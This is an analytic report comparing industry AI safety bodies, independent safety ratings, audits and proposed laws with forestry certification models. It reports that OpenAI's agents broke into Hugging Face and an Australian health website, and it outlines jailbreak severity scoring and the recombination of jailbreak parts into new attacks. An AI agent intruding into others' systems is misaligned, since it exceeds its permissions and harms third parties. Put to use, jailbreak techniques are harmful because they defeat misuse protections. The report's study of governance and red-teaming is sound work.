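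Who sponsors a scheme seems to matter less than whether anyone can punish a firm for ignoring it. The nuclear institute and the Alliance were both industry bodies, and firms changed their conduct under both. FSC has the strictest forestry standard and gives business only a third of the votes, but most matched studies find no effect on deforestation. The sponsor may still matter indirectly, because an association that depends on its members' dues has little reason to expel them.

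## Industry standards bodies and independent safety ratings in AI

The companies that build the most capable AI systems have had a joint safety association, the Frontier Model Forum, since 2023. It mainly writes guidance for its members. Their fees fund it, so it has as little reason to punish them as the chemical industry's association had. Outside groups began grading the same companies on safety in 2024, whether or not the companies agreed to it. Neither the Forum nor these groups label products, and chatbots carry no equivalent of the FSC or SFI logo.

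In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and code. Over the following months the leading AI companies promised a new standards authority and more access for outside evaluators.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, which announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta had joined. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), named the same six members when he testified to a House subcommittee in June 2026, so Elon Musk's company xAI was still not a member. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees fund it and a board of their representatives oversees it. It has the same legal form as American chambers of commerce, but says it does no lobbying.

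The Frontier Model Forum's 2023 *Our purpose* promised an advisory board of outsiders with varied backgrounds to help guide its strategy. The Forum's current description of its governance mentions only the director and the members' board. The Sustainable Forestry Initiative (SFI) had gone further by the end of its first eight years, when environmental groups held a third of its board seats.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership*, a company that wants to join must show that it can build or widely deploy frontier models, defined as general-purpose models that outperform everything that has been in wide use for at least a year. It must also publicly acknowledge that such models are risky, publish guidelines for assessing and reducing the risks, and support outside research. It needs a review process that could delay or suspend a release, and it must promise to fund the Forum for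 at least three years.

Like the codes of Responsible Care, these conditions concern procedures. A company needs a process that could stop a release, but the conditions do not specify how dangerous a model must be for the company to stop it. They also apply to applicants, and include no penalty for a member that later weakens its guidelines. A member's firmest obligation seems to be financial.

The Forum's main work on standards concerns frontier AI frameworks, documents in which a developer states which dangerous abilities it will test for and what protections it will add if a model has them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) claims that the Forum played a key role in pioneering them, and the Forum has published a series of technical reports on how to carry them out. But each company writes its own framework, so one might restrict a model that gives a novice some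 help making a pathogen, while another might wait until the help is reliable. Both would have a framework, much as two timber companies could both follow the SFI of 1994 while measuring themselves against different criteria.

In a more general issue brief of 12 May, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) argues that sharing information, reporting incidents and responding to them need separate arrangements, because a single system for all three could be too broad to act on or too narrow for proper oversight. The Forum's news list also includes research grants from its AI Safety Fund, which made its first awards in April 2024.

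The clearest example of joint action by members of the Frontier Model Forum is the information-sharing agreement they signed in March 2025. It covers flaws in models, threats from people who might misuse them, and worrying capabilities, according to the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*. If one company finds a phrasing that gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent, it can warn competitors, whose models may respond the same way, so that they can block the phrasing before anyone tries it. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reports that members have exchanged collections of such attacks and improved their protections as a result.

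This is plausible, since no company wants its product used in a chemical attack. Responsible Care likewise did better on accidents, which its members had their own reasons to prevent. But because the exchanges are confidential, outsiders have to rely on the members' own claims of improvement.

The Forum also serves its members' commercial interests. City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment* describes how Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have used the Forum to share information about competitors that copy their models through distillation, which trains a cheaper model on the answers of an expensive one. Stopping distillation protects the members' prices. This is expected of a trade association and doesn't make the safety work insincere, but it fits Fischer and Lyon's assumption that an industry sponsor looks after industry profits.

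### A scale for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Forum published a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, which looks more like a technical standard. A jailbreak is a way around the protections that stop a model from helping with harmful requests. Companies have rated the severity of jailbreaks in different ways, and the draft would give them one scale for those that help with cyberattacks. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* compares the framework to CVSS, the scoring system that software companies use for security flaws.

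The framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four components. The first two in the table measure how severe the jailbreak is, and the other two measure how likely people are to use it.

| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than tools or models already available | About as capable as the model with no protections |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
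| Ease of deployment | Needs an expert to steer it | A novice can run an automated attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes costly computing or privileged access | Anyone can look it up |

The scores combine into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most because it limits how far the other three scores can raise or lower the rating. For example, a jailbreak might get a model to flood a website with traffic until it stops working. Criminals already sell that service, so the capability gain is 0, and the jailbreak isn't rated as serious just because it is easy to find.

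Capability gain depends on what else is available at the time. A jailbreak that produces a malicious program today would score lower next year if a freely downloadable model could write the same kind of program by then, even though the program would be just as harmful. This makes sense for a security team deciding what to repair first, but falling scores would not be good evidence that AI was getting safer.

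Anthropic had published a similar draft scale in July. The Frontier Model Forum (2026) is accepting comments on the joint version until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then. The finished scale will grade jailbreaks rather than companies, so a developer can't pass or fail it, but it could help a customer or an auditor compare two companies' flaws.

### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

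OpenAI, Anthropic and Google want a second body with a larger role. The idea began with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who called in July 2026 for an American organisation to test the most powerful systems before release. He thought industry should provide most of the money, because testing would need first-rate staff and a great deal of computing. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that the three companies were working on the idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

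Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies were going ahead without government oversight. They hoped to launch the group, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early in 2027. In September, the press described it as still a plan, with a working group considering candidates for chief executive.

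Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight, but that plan stalled because a draft executive order lacked support within the Trump administration (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The heads of Meta and Nvidia had also publicly opposed it, according to a Chinese account of The Information's reporting (李, 2026, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*). The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already said that the leading developers must set up such a body even without government support (etnet, 2026, *【ＡＩ】Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構*).

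The authority would support third-party testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and spell out how companies should carry out their voluntary promises. It would also certify outside auditors, which in forestry is the accreditor's job. FSC's auditors were stricter when their accreditor inspected them, so certifying auditors could be the most useful of the four tasks, provided the authority is willing to suspend an auditor its own members have chosen.

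As of September, the working group had not settled who could join or how the authority would divide the work with the government's small testing centre. Some members wanted the authority to test models itself because they doubted that the centre could keep up. Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download, were not expected to be in the first round of assessments, though their models could come under the standards later if they became capable enough. Stan adds that the authority's enforcement powers had not been set out.

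The companies are modeling their planned authority on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American stockbrokers, inspects them and can fine or expel them. The planned authority would lack two of FINRA's advantages. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, has to approve FINRA's rules and can overturn its decisions. Most firms that sell securities to the public must also belong to FINRA by law, so expulsion more or less puts a broker out of business. An AI developer that left a voluntary authority could keep selling its models, unless large customers or a government insisted on membership.

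Critics object to the plan for opposite reasons. Some think it would do too little. Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. A person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's previous attempt at self-regulation, told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to answer public worry.

Others fear that the authority would impose too much on the wrong companies. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to his largest competitors writing them. Such rules could hurt smaller companies by being expensive to follow. If the required tests cost $5 million per model, testing one model would take 0.01% of sales at a company that sells $50 billion a year, but 25% at one that sells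 $20 million. Small forest owners have the same difficulty with audits. Cohere would gain from looser rules, though, just as its competitors might gain from costly ones.

### Outside auditors and embedded assessors

On 29 September, while the three companies were still planning their authority, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on safety controls. The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* describes the accord's four layers. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, and an internal team should check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor should then assess the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board should read the auditors' reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

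The accord is voluntary and carries no penalties. AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a critical commentary, argues that every signatory already had all four layers, and that the companies had been publicly demanding stricter rules than the ones they signed. It also suggests that the signatories could benefit if Congress later turned the accord into law, because they would comply immediately while smaller competitors had to build the same layers from scratch.

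On 3 December, the companies met administration officials and agreed to hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date.

The accord does not specify what the auditor should test. An auditor could confirm that a company's controls work as intended without judging whether they are strict enough, much as Responsible Care's auditors checked management systems rather than pollution. The companies also choose and pay their auditors, as forest owners do, so they can pick lenient ones.

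A separate project, Appia, might supply some of the missing detail. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes it as an effort to turn international standards into practical criteria that third parties can use to check models, infrastructure and applications. If several auditors used the same criteria, their findings would at least be comparable.

Some developers have also promised to let evaluators work inside the company. An ordinary outside evaluator gets access to a model for a limited time and looks for dangerous abilities or weak protections. An embedded evaluator could also learn how the company uses the model, what its staff worry about and which tests it decided not to run. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic said it would set up a programme for embedded evaluators, and Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access" to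 OpenAI's internal systems.

OpenAI's programme, announced on 16 November, is narrower. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that staff from four organisations will act as embedded assessors, each with a limited subject. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo Research, one of the four, says that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts its assessors, they must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

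OpenAI replied that its assessors could ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, and that it expected to deepen the arrangement over time. One of its managers said that the assessors would get deep access to some of the company's most sensitive tools and models. That access may be enough to check a particular claim about a model's behaviour, but it is less useful for finding a problem that the company hasn't mentioned. Employees with doubts may also not want to voice them if OpenAI will hear about the conversation.

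The assessors are independent in the sense that they work for other organisations, but OpenAI decides whom it admits and what they see. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress on 30 November to make embedded evaluators compulsory, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. Such a law could take those decisions away from the companies.

### Grades that companies do not ask for

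The best-known outside rating is the AI Safety Index of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that became widely known in 2023 for an open letter calling for a pause in the training of the most powerful models. The index resembles a school report. In the edition of December 2025, the institute collected evidence on eight developers, using 35 indicators such as whether a company lets outsiders test its models and whether it protects whistleblowers. The evidence came from public documents and from a questionnaire to the companies. Eight outside specialists then graded each company in six domains:

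- how it assesses risks;
- the harm its current products do;
- its safety framework;
- its plans for preventing a catastrophe from AI beyond human control, which the index calls existential safety;
- its governance and accountability;
- how much information it shares.

The institute averages the grades. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+ overall, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five, including xAI and Meta, got a D or slightly lower. No company got higher than a D for existential safety.

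An average grade can hide a company's weakest domain. On the usual American scale, where a B is worth 3 points and an F is worth 0, a company with five Bs and one F would average 2.5, between a C+ and a B−. The same company would fail under a pass-or-fail label that required a minimum grade in every domain. A reader who cared only about catastrophes would do better to look at the existential safety grade alone.

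SaferAI, a French nonprofit, takes a narrower approach, rating how well a company manages risk. It gives a percentage score based mostly on the company's published framework. Both organisations published ratings in July 2025, which makes the ratings easy to compare.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2025 | SaferAI, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 35% |
| OpenAI | C | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | C− | 20% |
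| Meta | D | 22% |
| xAI | D | 18% |

SaferAI and the index agree on the leaders, but SaferAI put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while the index put Google DeepMind clearly ahead. They probably differ because they measure different things, since a company can have a thin framework and still do well on present harms or openness. All these grades predate the Hugging Face break-in, so they are weak evidence of how the companies stand at the end of 2026.

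Both ratings depend heavily on what companies choose to publish. A developer with a well-written framework may get a better mark than one that takes more care but publishes less, and neither rater can check whether staff follow the framework. The models themselves are easier to examine. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains how the research organisation FAR.AI tests them directly. Its researchers broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts and wrote software that recombined the parts into new attacks. They then ran several hundred thousand prompts against models from different developers and compared the results with a single minimum standard.

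Developers usually compare a model's protections with those of its predecessor. If the old model resisted 40% of attacks and the new one resists 60%, the developer can truthfully report a large improvement, even if a competitor's model resists 95%. A common test reveals this gap without needing anyone's permission. But it covers only protection against misuse, so a buyer can't use it to judge other risks, such as whether a company's agents might break into someone else's computers during a training run.

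Some of the raters' funding comes from people with a stake in the AI companies. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #86* claims that Anthropic's leaders are roughly the only funders of organisations that work on AI safety, and that this discourages criticism of the company. The center had just organised a public statement against Anthropic when it published this. The funding claim is an exaggeration, since the Future of Life Institute, for example, got its largest gift from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum.

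The worry is still reasonable. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the institute, led an early investment round in Anthropic, the top-ranked company in its index. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was near the bottom, gave the institute $10 million in 2015. Neither connection shows that the grades, which outside specialists award, are biased, but a trade association with similar ties would face hard questions.

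People also move between the two sides. The candidates for scientific adviser to the planned authority include Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation nonprofit METR, although some of those listed had not been approached. SaferAI's head of standardisation, James Gealy, helps write European and international standards for AI risk management, according to FS Club's *James Gealy On AI Safety Standards For Frontier Models* (2026). Such moves bring in expertise that companies would otherwise keep to themselves, but they make the two sides somewhat less independent of each other.

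The table compares the main arrangements. The entries for the planned authority reflect the proposals of September 2026.

| | Frontier Model Forum | Planned authority | Audits under the accord | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Six developers | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Six companies, with the White House | Future of Life Institute |
| Funder | Members' fees | Mostly industry, on Hassabis's proposal | Each company pays its auditor | Donations |
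| Company's consent | Needed | Needed, unless a law requires membership | Needed | Not needed |
| Access to internal evidence | What members share in confidence | Undecided | Controls and monitoring | Questionnaire answers only |
| Form | Guidance, with no rating of companies | Undecided | Auditor's report to the board | Letter grades |
| Consequence of failure | None published | Undecided | Review by a board committee | Bad publicity |

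The arrangements that give outsiders access to a company's internal information require its permission, and the one that doesn't require permission relies on what the company discloses. FSC's auditors, despite their faults, can inspect the forest and withhold certification, but no AI body yet has both access to the company and a certificate to withhold.

### Laws on outside verification

A government can require companies to accept a verifier they would not have chosen. *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (Random Lengths News, 2026) summarises two laws California has passed that prepare for this. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, which can assess AI systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state register of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency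 and integrity.

On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would go much further. The state would set minimum standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and deployment. It could also order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency and limit the use of AI to design its own successors. The two existing laws presumably do not make verification compulsory, since the recommendations would. They govern who may call themselves a verifier, but it is unclear how many developers will want to use one. Retailers such as Home Depot created that demand in forestry, and large customers or insurers could do so in AI, but a legal requirement would be more dependable.

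In June, OpenAI proposed that a federal law adopt Illinois's SB 315, a measure for the most advanced AI, together with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Under the proposal, federal law would then override state law. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI calls this "reverse federalism" and that the proposal came out in the same week as a bipartisan draft bill, the Great American AI Act.

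OpenAI also wanted a stronger federal testing centre, and the present one is weak. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) found in November that the centre, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the administration could then soften findings the industry disliked, though others hope the arrangement will bring the centre more money.

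Federal requirements for outside verification are still proposals. Amodei's list for Congress includes the embedded evaluators, compulsory risk assessments and a government power to halt a model that is too dangerous to contain. The Business Times reports that Democratic victories in the November elections and public concern about AI have made safety legislation more likely. If Congress follows OpenAI's plan, the federal law would replace the states' rules, copying some of them. Any compulsory verification California adopts would then survive only if Congress included a similar requirement in the federal law or let states require more.

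## What the label models predict for AI

Several researchers have modeled the incentives of AI developers, but apparently none has modeled two sponsors that set rival standards for those developers. Applying Fischer and Lyon's model to AI therefore means inferring from markets with ordinary labels.

*AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and colleagues, 2021) applies general research on certification to AI. It distinguishes qualities that outsiders can establish by testing a system many times, such as bias, from "Potemkin attributes" that only insiders can know, such as how thoroughly the developer tested it. For example, outsiders can measure how well a model resists jailbreaks by trying thousands of them, but they can't learn from this which tests the developer skipped.

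Cihon and colleagues also describe two ways certification can fail. A company may display the certificate without meeting its requirements, or it may meet every requirement without producing the intended benefit. A chemical plant that passed its Responsible Care audit but kept polluting as before would be an example of the second.

### How the parts of the model correspond

| Part of the model | In forestry | For an AI developer |
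|---|---|---|
| Stringency, s | Wider unlogged strips, smaller clear-cuts | More tests, stronger protections, a lower level of danger at which the developer holds back a model |
| Cost of improvement, θ | Timber left standing, audit fees | Staff and computing for tests, later releases, requests the product refuses |
| Price premium, p(s) − p(0) | A higher price, or a large customer kept | Business contracts, cheaper insurance, easier recruitment, lighter regulation |
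| Industry label | SFI | The Frontier Model Forum's guidance, or a certificate from the planned standards authority |
| NGO label | FSC | An independent rating, such as the AI Safety Index |

The last row is the loosest match because developers do not apply for a rating. The premium is the hardest part to measure, and the rest of the model depends on it.

### Whether safer AI earns a premium

*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) argues that developers cannot charge more for safety because customers can't distinguish it from marketing. It cites a survey of 56 people working in venture capital, 73% of whom agreed that companies with stronger responsible-AI practices were likely to do better financially. Only 27% thought they had in-house expertise on the subject, and 14% rated their own ability to assess the risks as good. Investors may therefore be willing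 to reward careful companies but unable to identify them. The paper's diagnosis supports the certification it advocates, which is a reason for caution, but the survey does point to the problem that labels are meant to solve.

Business customers have a direct reason to pay for some kinds of safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models an AI developer that sells model access to several competing companies. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. That would hurt the agency's reputation, so the agency would pay more for a model that makes this mistake less often.

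The developer gets only part of that benefit, because each client bargains over the fee. Suppose a safer model would save ten clients $1 million each, and the developer could recover half of that through higher fees. It would spend up to $5 million on the improvement, although the total saving would be $10 million. Tsoy finds that the developer may therefore invest less in safety than would maximize the industry's profits.

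Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, and customers are less likely to pay a premium to reduce those. The travel agency loses nothing directly if the AI model it uses could also help someone make a pathogen. Buyers in Fischer and Lyon's model pay to protect forests they may never visit, and AI customers would need a similar concern for strangers.

Experiments with consumers give mixed results. In *The Data-Dollars Tradeoff* (2026), participants could bid for a label that guaranteed their personal data would not leak, and their average bid was close to the theoretical optimum. But the label protected the buyers themselves, and no real label can guarantee that data will never leak. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"* (2024) found that calling a car's AI "trustworthy" had no significant effect on whether people felt positive about such technology or trusted it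 to serve their interests. However, that study measured attitudes rather than payments, and calling an AI trustworthy is a much weaker signal than certifying it.

Insurers could provide a premium by charging careful developers less, and researchers could do so by accepting lower pay to work for them. Measuring either premium would require comparing developers that have similar products but different ratings. Otherwise, a company might appear to be rewarded for safety when customers or recruits simply preferred its models.

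A government could also create a premium by law. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that a public commission license private standard setters, which would audit participating developers every year. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its model. The certificate would be worth $50 million a year to a developer that expected such claims to cost that much, even if no customer had heard of the certificate.

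But every licensed body's certificate would bring the same legal protection, so a developer would have little reason to choose a stricter body than it had to. Similarly, sellers in Lerner and Tirole's model pick the most lenient certifier that will do. The proposal presents competition between these bodies as an advantage because it should keep the cost of compliance down. Competition could also keep standards down, depending on the minimum that the commission required for a license.

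### Four predictions and the record so far

| Prediction | What would refute it |
|---|---|
| The industry sets its standard where all members can comply | A member fails the standard and loses its certificate or membership |
| The industry loosens its standard as a strict rating gains influence | The industry tightens its limits after large customers or insurers begin to rely on a rating |
| Few developers score well on the strict rating | Most developers get a B or better without the rater relaxing its criteria |
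| The industry offers legislators its standard in place of a rule | Developers go on supporting a rule stricter than their own standard when it is close to passing |

**A small industry association is likely to set a standard that every member can meet.** The Frontier Model Forum has only six members, so it might lose a sixth of its membership if it set a standard that one of them couldn't meet. Profit alone would not lead to this prediction, because in Fischer and Lyon's example with evenly spread costs, the association earns the most from a standard that fewer than half of the firms adopt.

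The record so far fits the models' prediction, since each member writes its own safety framework. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) likewise criticizes developers' voluntary commitments in general because the companies design them, define the risks and choose the criteria for judging themselves. An innocent explanation is also possible. Researchers are still working out how to test these systems, and a young association might reasonably begin with guidance.

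The planned standards authority should be a better test. According to ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026), it would set practical benchmarks for promises its three founders have already made publicly, and a company could fail a benchmark. 李 reports that the authority would also set the criteria for which models need assessment. If only a few careful companies had to comply, the standard could be fairly strict and still suit them all, but it would not affect other developers.

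The prediction that the industry standard will loosen is the weakest of the four for AI. In Fischer and Lyon's model, the association loosens its standard because its lowest-cost firms leave for the NGO label. An AI company doesn't have to leave the Forum to be rated well. Anthropic is a member and also had the joint highest grade in the AI Safety Index. Without departures, the reason for loosening the standard largely disappears.

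The prediction is also untested, since bad publicity is still the main penalty for a poor grade. Developers promised more outside scrutiny in late 2026, which is the opposite of loosening, but they did so after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and that attack is a likelier cause than any rating. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* also notes that companies revise their commitments unilaterally and that no institution can force a company to withdraw a model, so loosening would be easy.

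**Few good grades.** No company got higher than a C+ in the AI Safety Index of December 2025. This fits the prediction that few companies would get good grades, but it doesn't entirely fit the model behind it, in which a few firms with low costs meet the strict standard because doing so is profitable. Perhaps the premium for meeting it is too small, or perhaps the raters base their grades on what they think safety requires rather than on what any company can profitably do.

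A rater can always produce low grades by being stricter, so changes over time are more informative than the grades themselves. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each rose by a third of a letter grade, while Anthropic's grade did not change. Changes this small could easily result from different indicators or graders. A rise of a full letter under fixed criteria would be better evidence that developers respond to the index.

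Some developers have asked for rules, which counts against the prediction that the industry will offer a standard in place of a rule. ETV Bharat reports that Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called on the US government to set formal safety standards and create a regulator. Anthropic's chief executive wants Congress to require embedded evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, rejects even industry-wide coordination on standards and wants each company to take responsibility for its own products.

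A company risks little by supporting a law that has no prospect of passing. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that OpenAI openly advocated licenses for powerful models in 2023, and that the federal government has since actively opposed states' attempts to regulate them. Companies' positions will be more informative when a strict bill is close to a vote and they have to decide whether to lobby for it, against it or for amendments.

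In Washington, the industry's plan followed the failure of a government plan, much as FSC followed the failure of the forest convention. The White House then asked for an industry standard to come before a rule. This is close to the label models' prediction, although the companies did not suggest that sequence. The government's assessment scheme for advanced models, set up by an executive order in June 2026, is also voluntary, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026).

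Australia's government, by contrast, announced on 10 November that it would legislate compulsory protections for frontier AI, as the law firm Piper Alderman explains in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Developers would have to allow independent evaluations and report incidents quickly, and a new regulator could seek significant penalties. On the same day, the government published the recommendations of a review into how OpenAI agents had got into an Australian government health website.

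Australia promised a law even though the three companies' plan for an authority had been public for nearly two months. But the government has not yet published a bill or said which models it would cover. If the final law mostly required companies to follow the industry's own standard, the prediction would be much better supported.

### A few large firms that cannot escape a rating

Fischer and Lyon assume many small firms, none of which matters much by itself. AI has a handful of leading developers, and one company's decision to join or leave a standard can change the result. Such a company can also bargain over the standard before it joins, which a small forest owner can't do. Smooth curves of costs and participation are therefore a poor guide to AI, where the outcome may depend on the negotiating position of one or two firms.

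A developer's costs also depend on what its rivals do. If it spends two more months on testing, it may lose many customers if competitors release their models in the meantime, but few if they wait too. Fischer and Lyon's model treats each firm's cost parameter, θ, as fixed, so it leaves out one of the main attractions of a joint standard, which is that each developer loses less business by testing longer when its rivals do the same.

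Ratings do not need a company's consent, and this changes the effect of a second label even more. SFI could draw a timber company away from FSC, but joining the Frontier Model Forum does not remove a company's grade from the AI Safety Index. The industry standard can still weaken the rating's effect by giving a company with a D something more flattering to show its customers. This depends on customers being confused about the labels, whereas Fischer and Lyon's model assumes that buyers are well informed.

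A model of journalism fits these ratings better. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) simulates developers who choose whether to make a safe product, and users who can consult reports about the developers before deciding whether to adopt it. The developers have no say in what the reports contain.

Suppose each adoption earns a developer b, safety costs it c, and a report is right with probability q. If all users follow the report, a safe developer earns qb − c on average and an unsafe one earns (1 − q)b. Safety pays if

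(2q − 1)b > c.

With b at 10 and c at 4, the report has to be right more than 70% of the time. If half of the users adopt the product regardless of the report, it has to be right more than 90% of the time. If only a third of users consider the report, even a perfect one is not enough.

In the simulations, safe development likewise collapses if the reports are too unreliable, if consulting them is too burdensome for users or if safety is too expensive. A rating based on public documents may be unreliable. OpenAI, whose agents carried out the Hugging Face attack, had shared the top grade in the index seven months earlier. One incident can't show that the grades were wrong, and a developer with more capable agents can cause harm in more ways. But the grade would have badly misled a customer who took it as a forecast of such incidents.

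### Three developers and two standards

Total improvement may also be the wrong measure for AI. Suppose three developers have costs of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6 per unit of improvement, and the premium is ln(1 + s) as before. Meeting a strict standard of 9 earns a premium of 2.30 but costs the first developer 1.8, the second 2.7 and the third 5.4, so only the first joins. Total improvement is 9, but the least careful developer does not improve.

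Now an industry body adds a standard of 1.5, which earns a premium of 0.92. All three developers can meet it at a profit. The first developer switches because it makes 0.62 under the new standard, compared with 0.50 under the strict one. Total improvement halves to 4.5, although the least careful developer's improvement rises from 0 to 1.5.

If an accurate rating replaces both standards, buyers know exactly how much each developer does. Each developer then chooses the level that earns it the most, where the premium for another unit, 1/(1 + s), equals θ. The three levels are 4, 2.3 and 0.7.

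| | Strict standard only | Strict and industry standards | Accurate rating only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with θ = 0.2 | 9 | 1.5 | 4 |
| Developer with θ = 0.3 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Developer with θ = 0.6 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Total improvement | 9 | 4.5 | 7 |
| Improvement by the least careful | 0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Yearly chance of a disaster | 19% | 10% | 9% |

The last row assumes that each developer has a 10% chance of causing a disaster in a year if it does nothing, and that every unit of improvement halves that chance. The first few units then reduce the risk far more than the rest, so three moderately careful developers are better than one very careful one. If each unit instead took one percentage point off the chance, the strict standard alone would give the lowest chance of disaster, at 20%, compared with 23% when both standards are available.

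The verdict on the industry standard therefore reverses depending on how harm adds up. For some AI harms, such as bad advice, the total is roughly the sum of what each developer causes, because each developer's mistakes affect its own users. With deliberate misuse, however, someone who wants help with a nerve agent can try models until one answers, so the strictest developer's protections achieve little if a careless developer's model is just as capable. For that kind of harm, a better measure of the standard is how much the least careful developer improves.

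The reversal would also occur if the strict sponsor could choose a standard other than 9. It would do better with about 6.8, which the first two developers could meet for a total of 13.6. If the industry standard were then added, the second developer would switch to it and the third would adopt it. The total would fall to 9.8, and the minimum would again rise from 0 to 1.5.

The industry standard's advantage for deliberate misuse depends on every developer joining. The third developer gains only 0.016 from the standard and would drop out if the industry body raised it from 1.5 to 1.6. If the third developer stayed out with the standard at 1.5, the total would be 3 and the minimum 0, so the industry standard would lose this advantage and still have the lower total. So far, the Frontier Model Forum does not include every leading developer, and the planned authority's first round of assessments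 was not expected to include them all either.

### The industry body or the independent rater

For harms that depend on the least careful developer, the industry body has the better case in principle. It could get all the leading companies to accept the same minimum and the same delays, so none would lose customers to a rival by testing for longer. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* draws on aviation and nuclear power to argue that such bodies can use the companies' existing expertise and resources. Voluntary promises may also outlast a government. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) notes that companies' 2023 commitments remained in place after the Biden administration's executive order on AI was rescinded, though this does not show that companies honour them.

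The body would need a way to punish members. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) models a race in which developers decide at each step whether to take precautions. Punishing every unsafe developer can make society worse off in some short races, because it also slows useful work. The paper instead proposes letting developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement and penalizing only those that sign and break it. The Frontier Model Forum has not published any such penalty.

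Independent checks would matter as well. *Beyond Training* (2026), which compares ways of governing AI systems already in use, rates several methods as blocked under pure self-regulation because they require a certifier that outsiders can trust. It leaves open whether an industry consortium with accredited laboratories or independent auditors could do better. The planned authority might become such a consortium, but some of its organisers also want it to test models itself. The Federation of American Scientists criticises a similar arrangement in the government's scheme, where the director of the National Security Agency both sets the threshold for advanced models and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake.

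Lawfare suggests a stronger version, modeled on the body that regulates American stockbrokers, with legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight. Compulsory membership would solve the problem of the third developer in the example, but it would also make the standard effectively a regulation, so the proposal gives little support for leaving matters to the industry. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) predicts a similar sequence, in which self-regulation is insufficient by itself but helps build what formal regulation will need.

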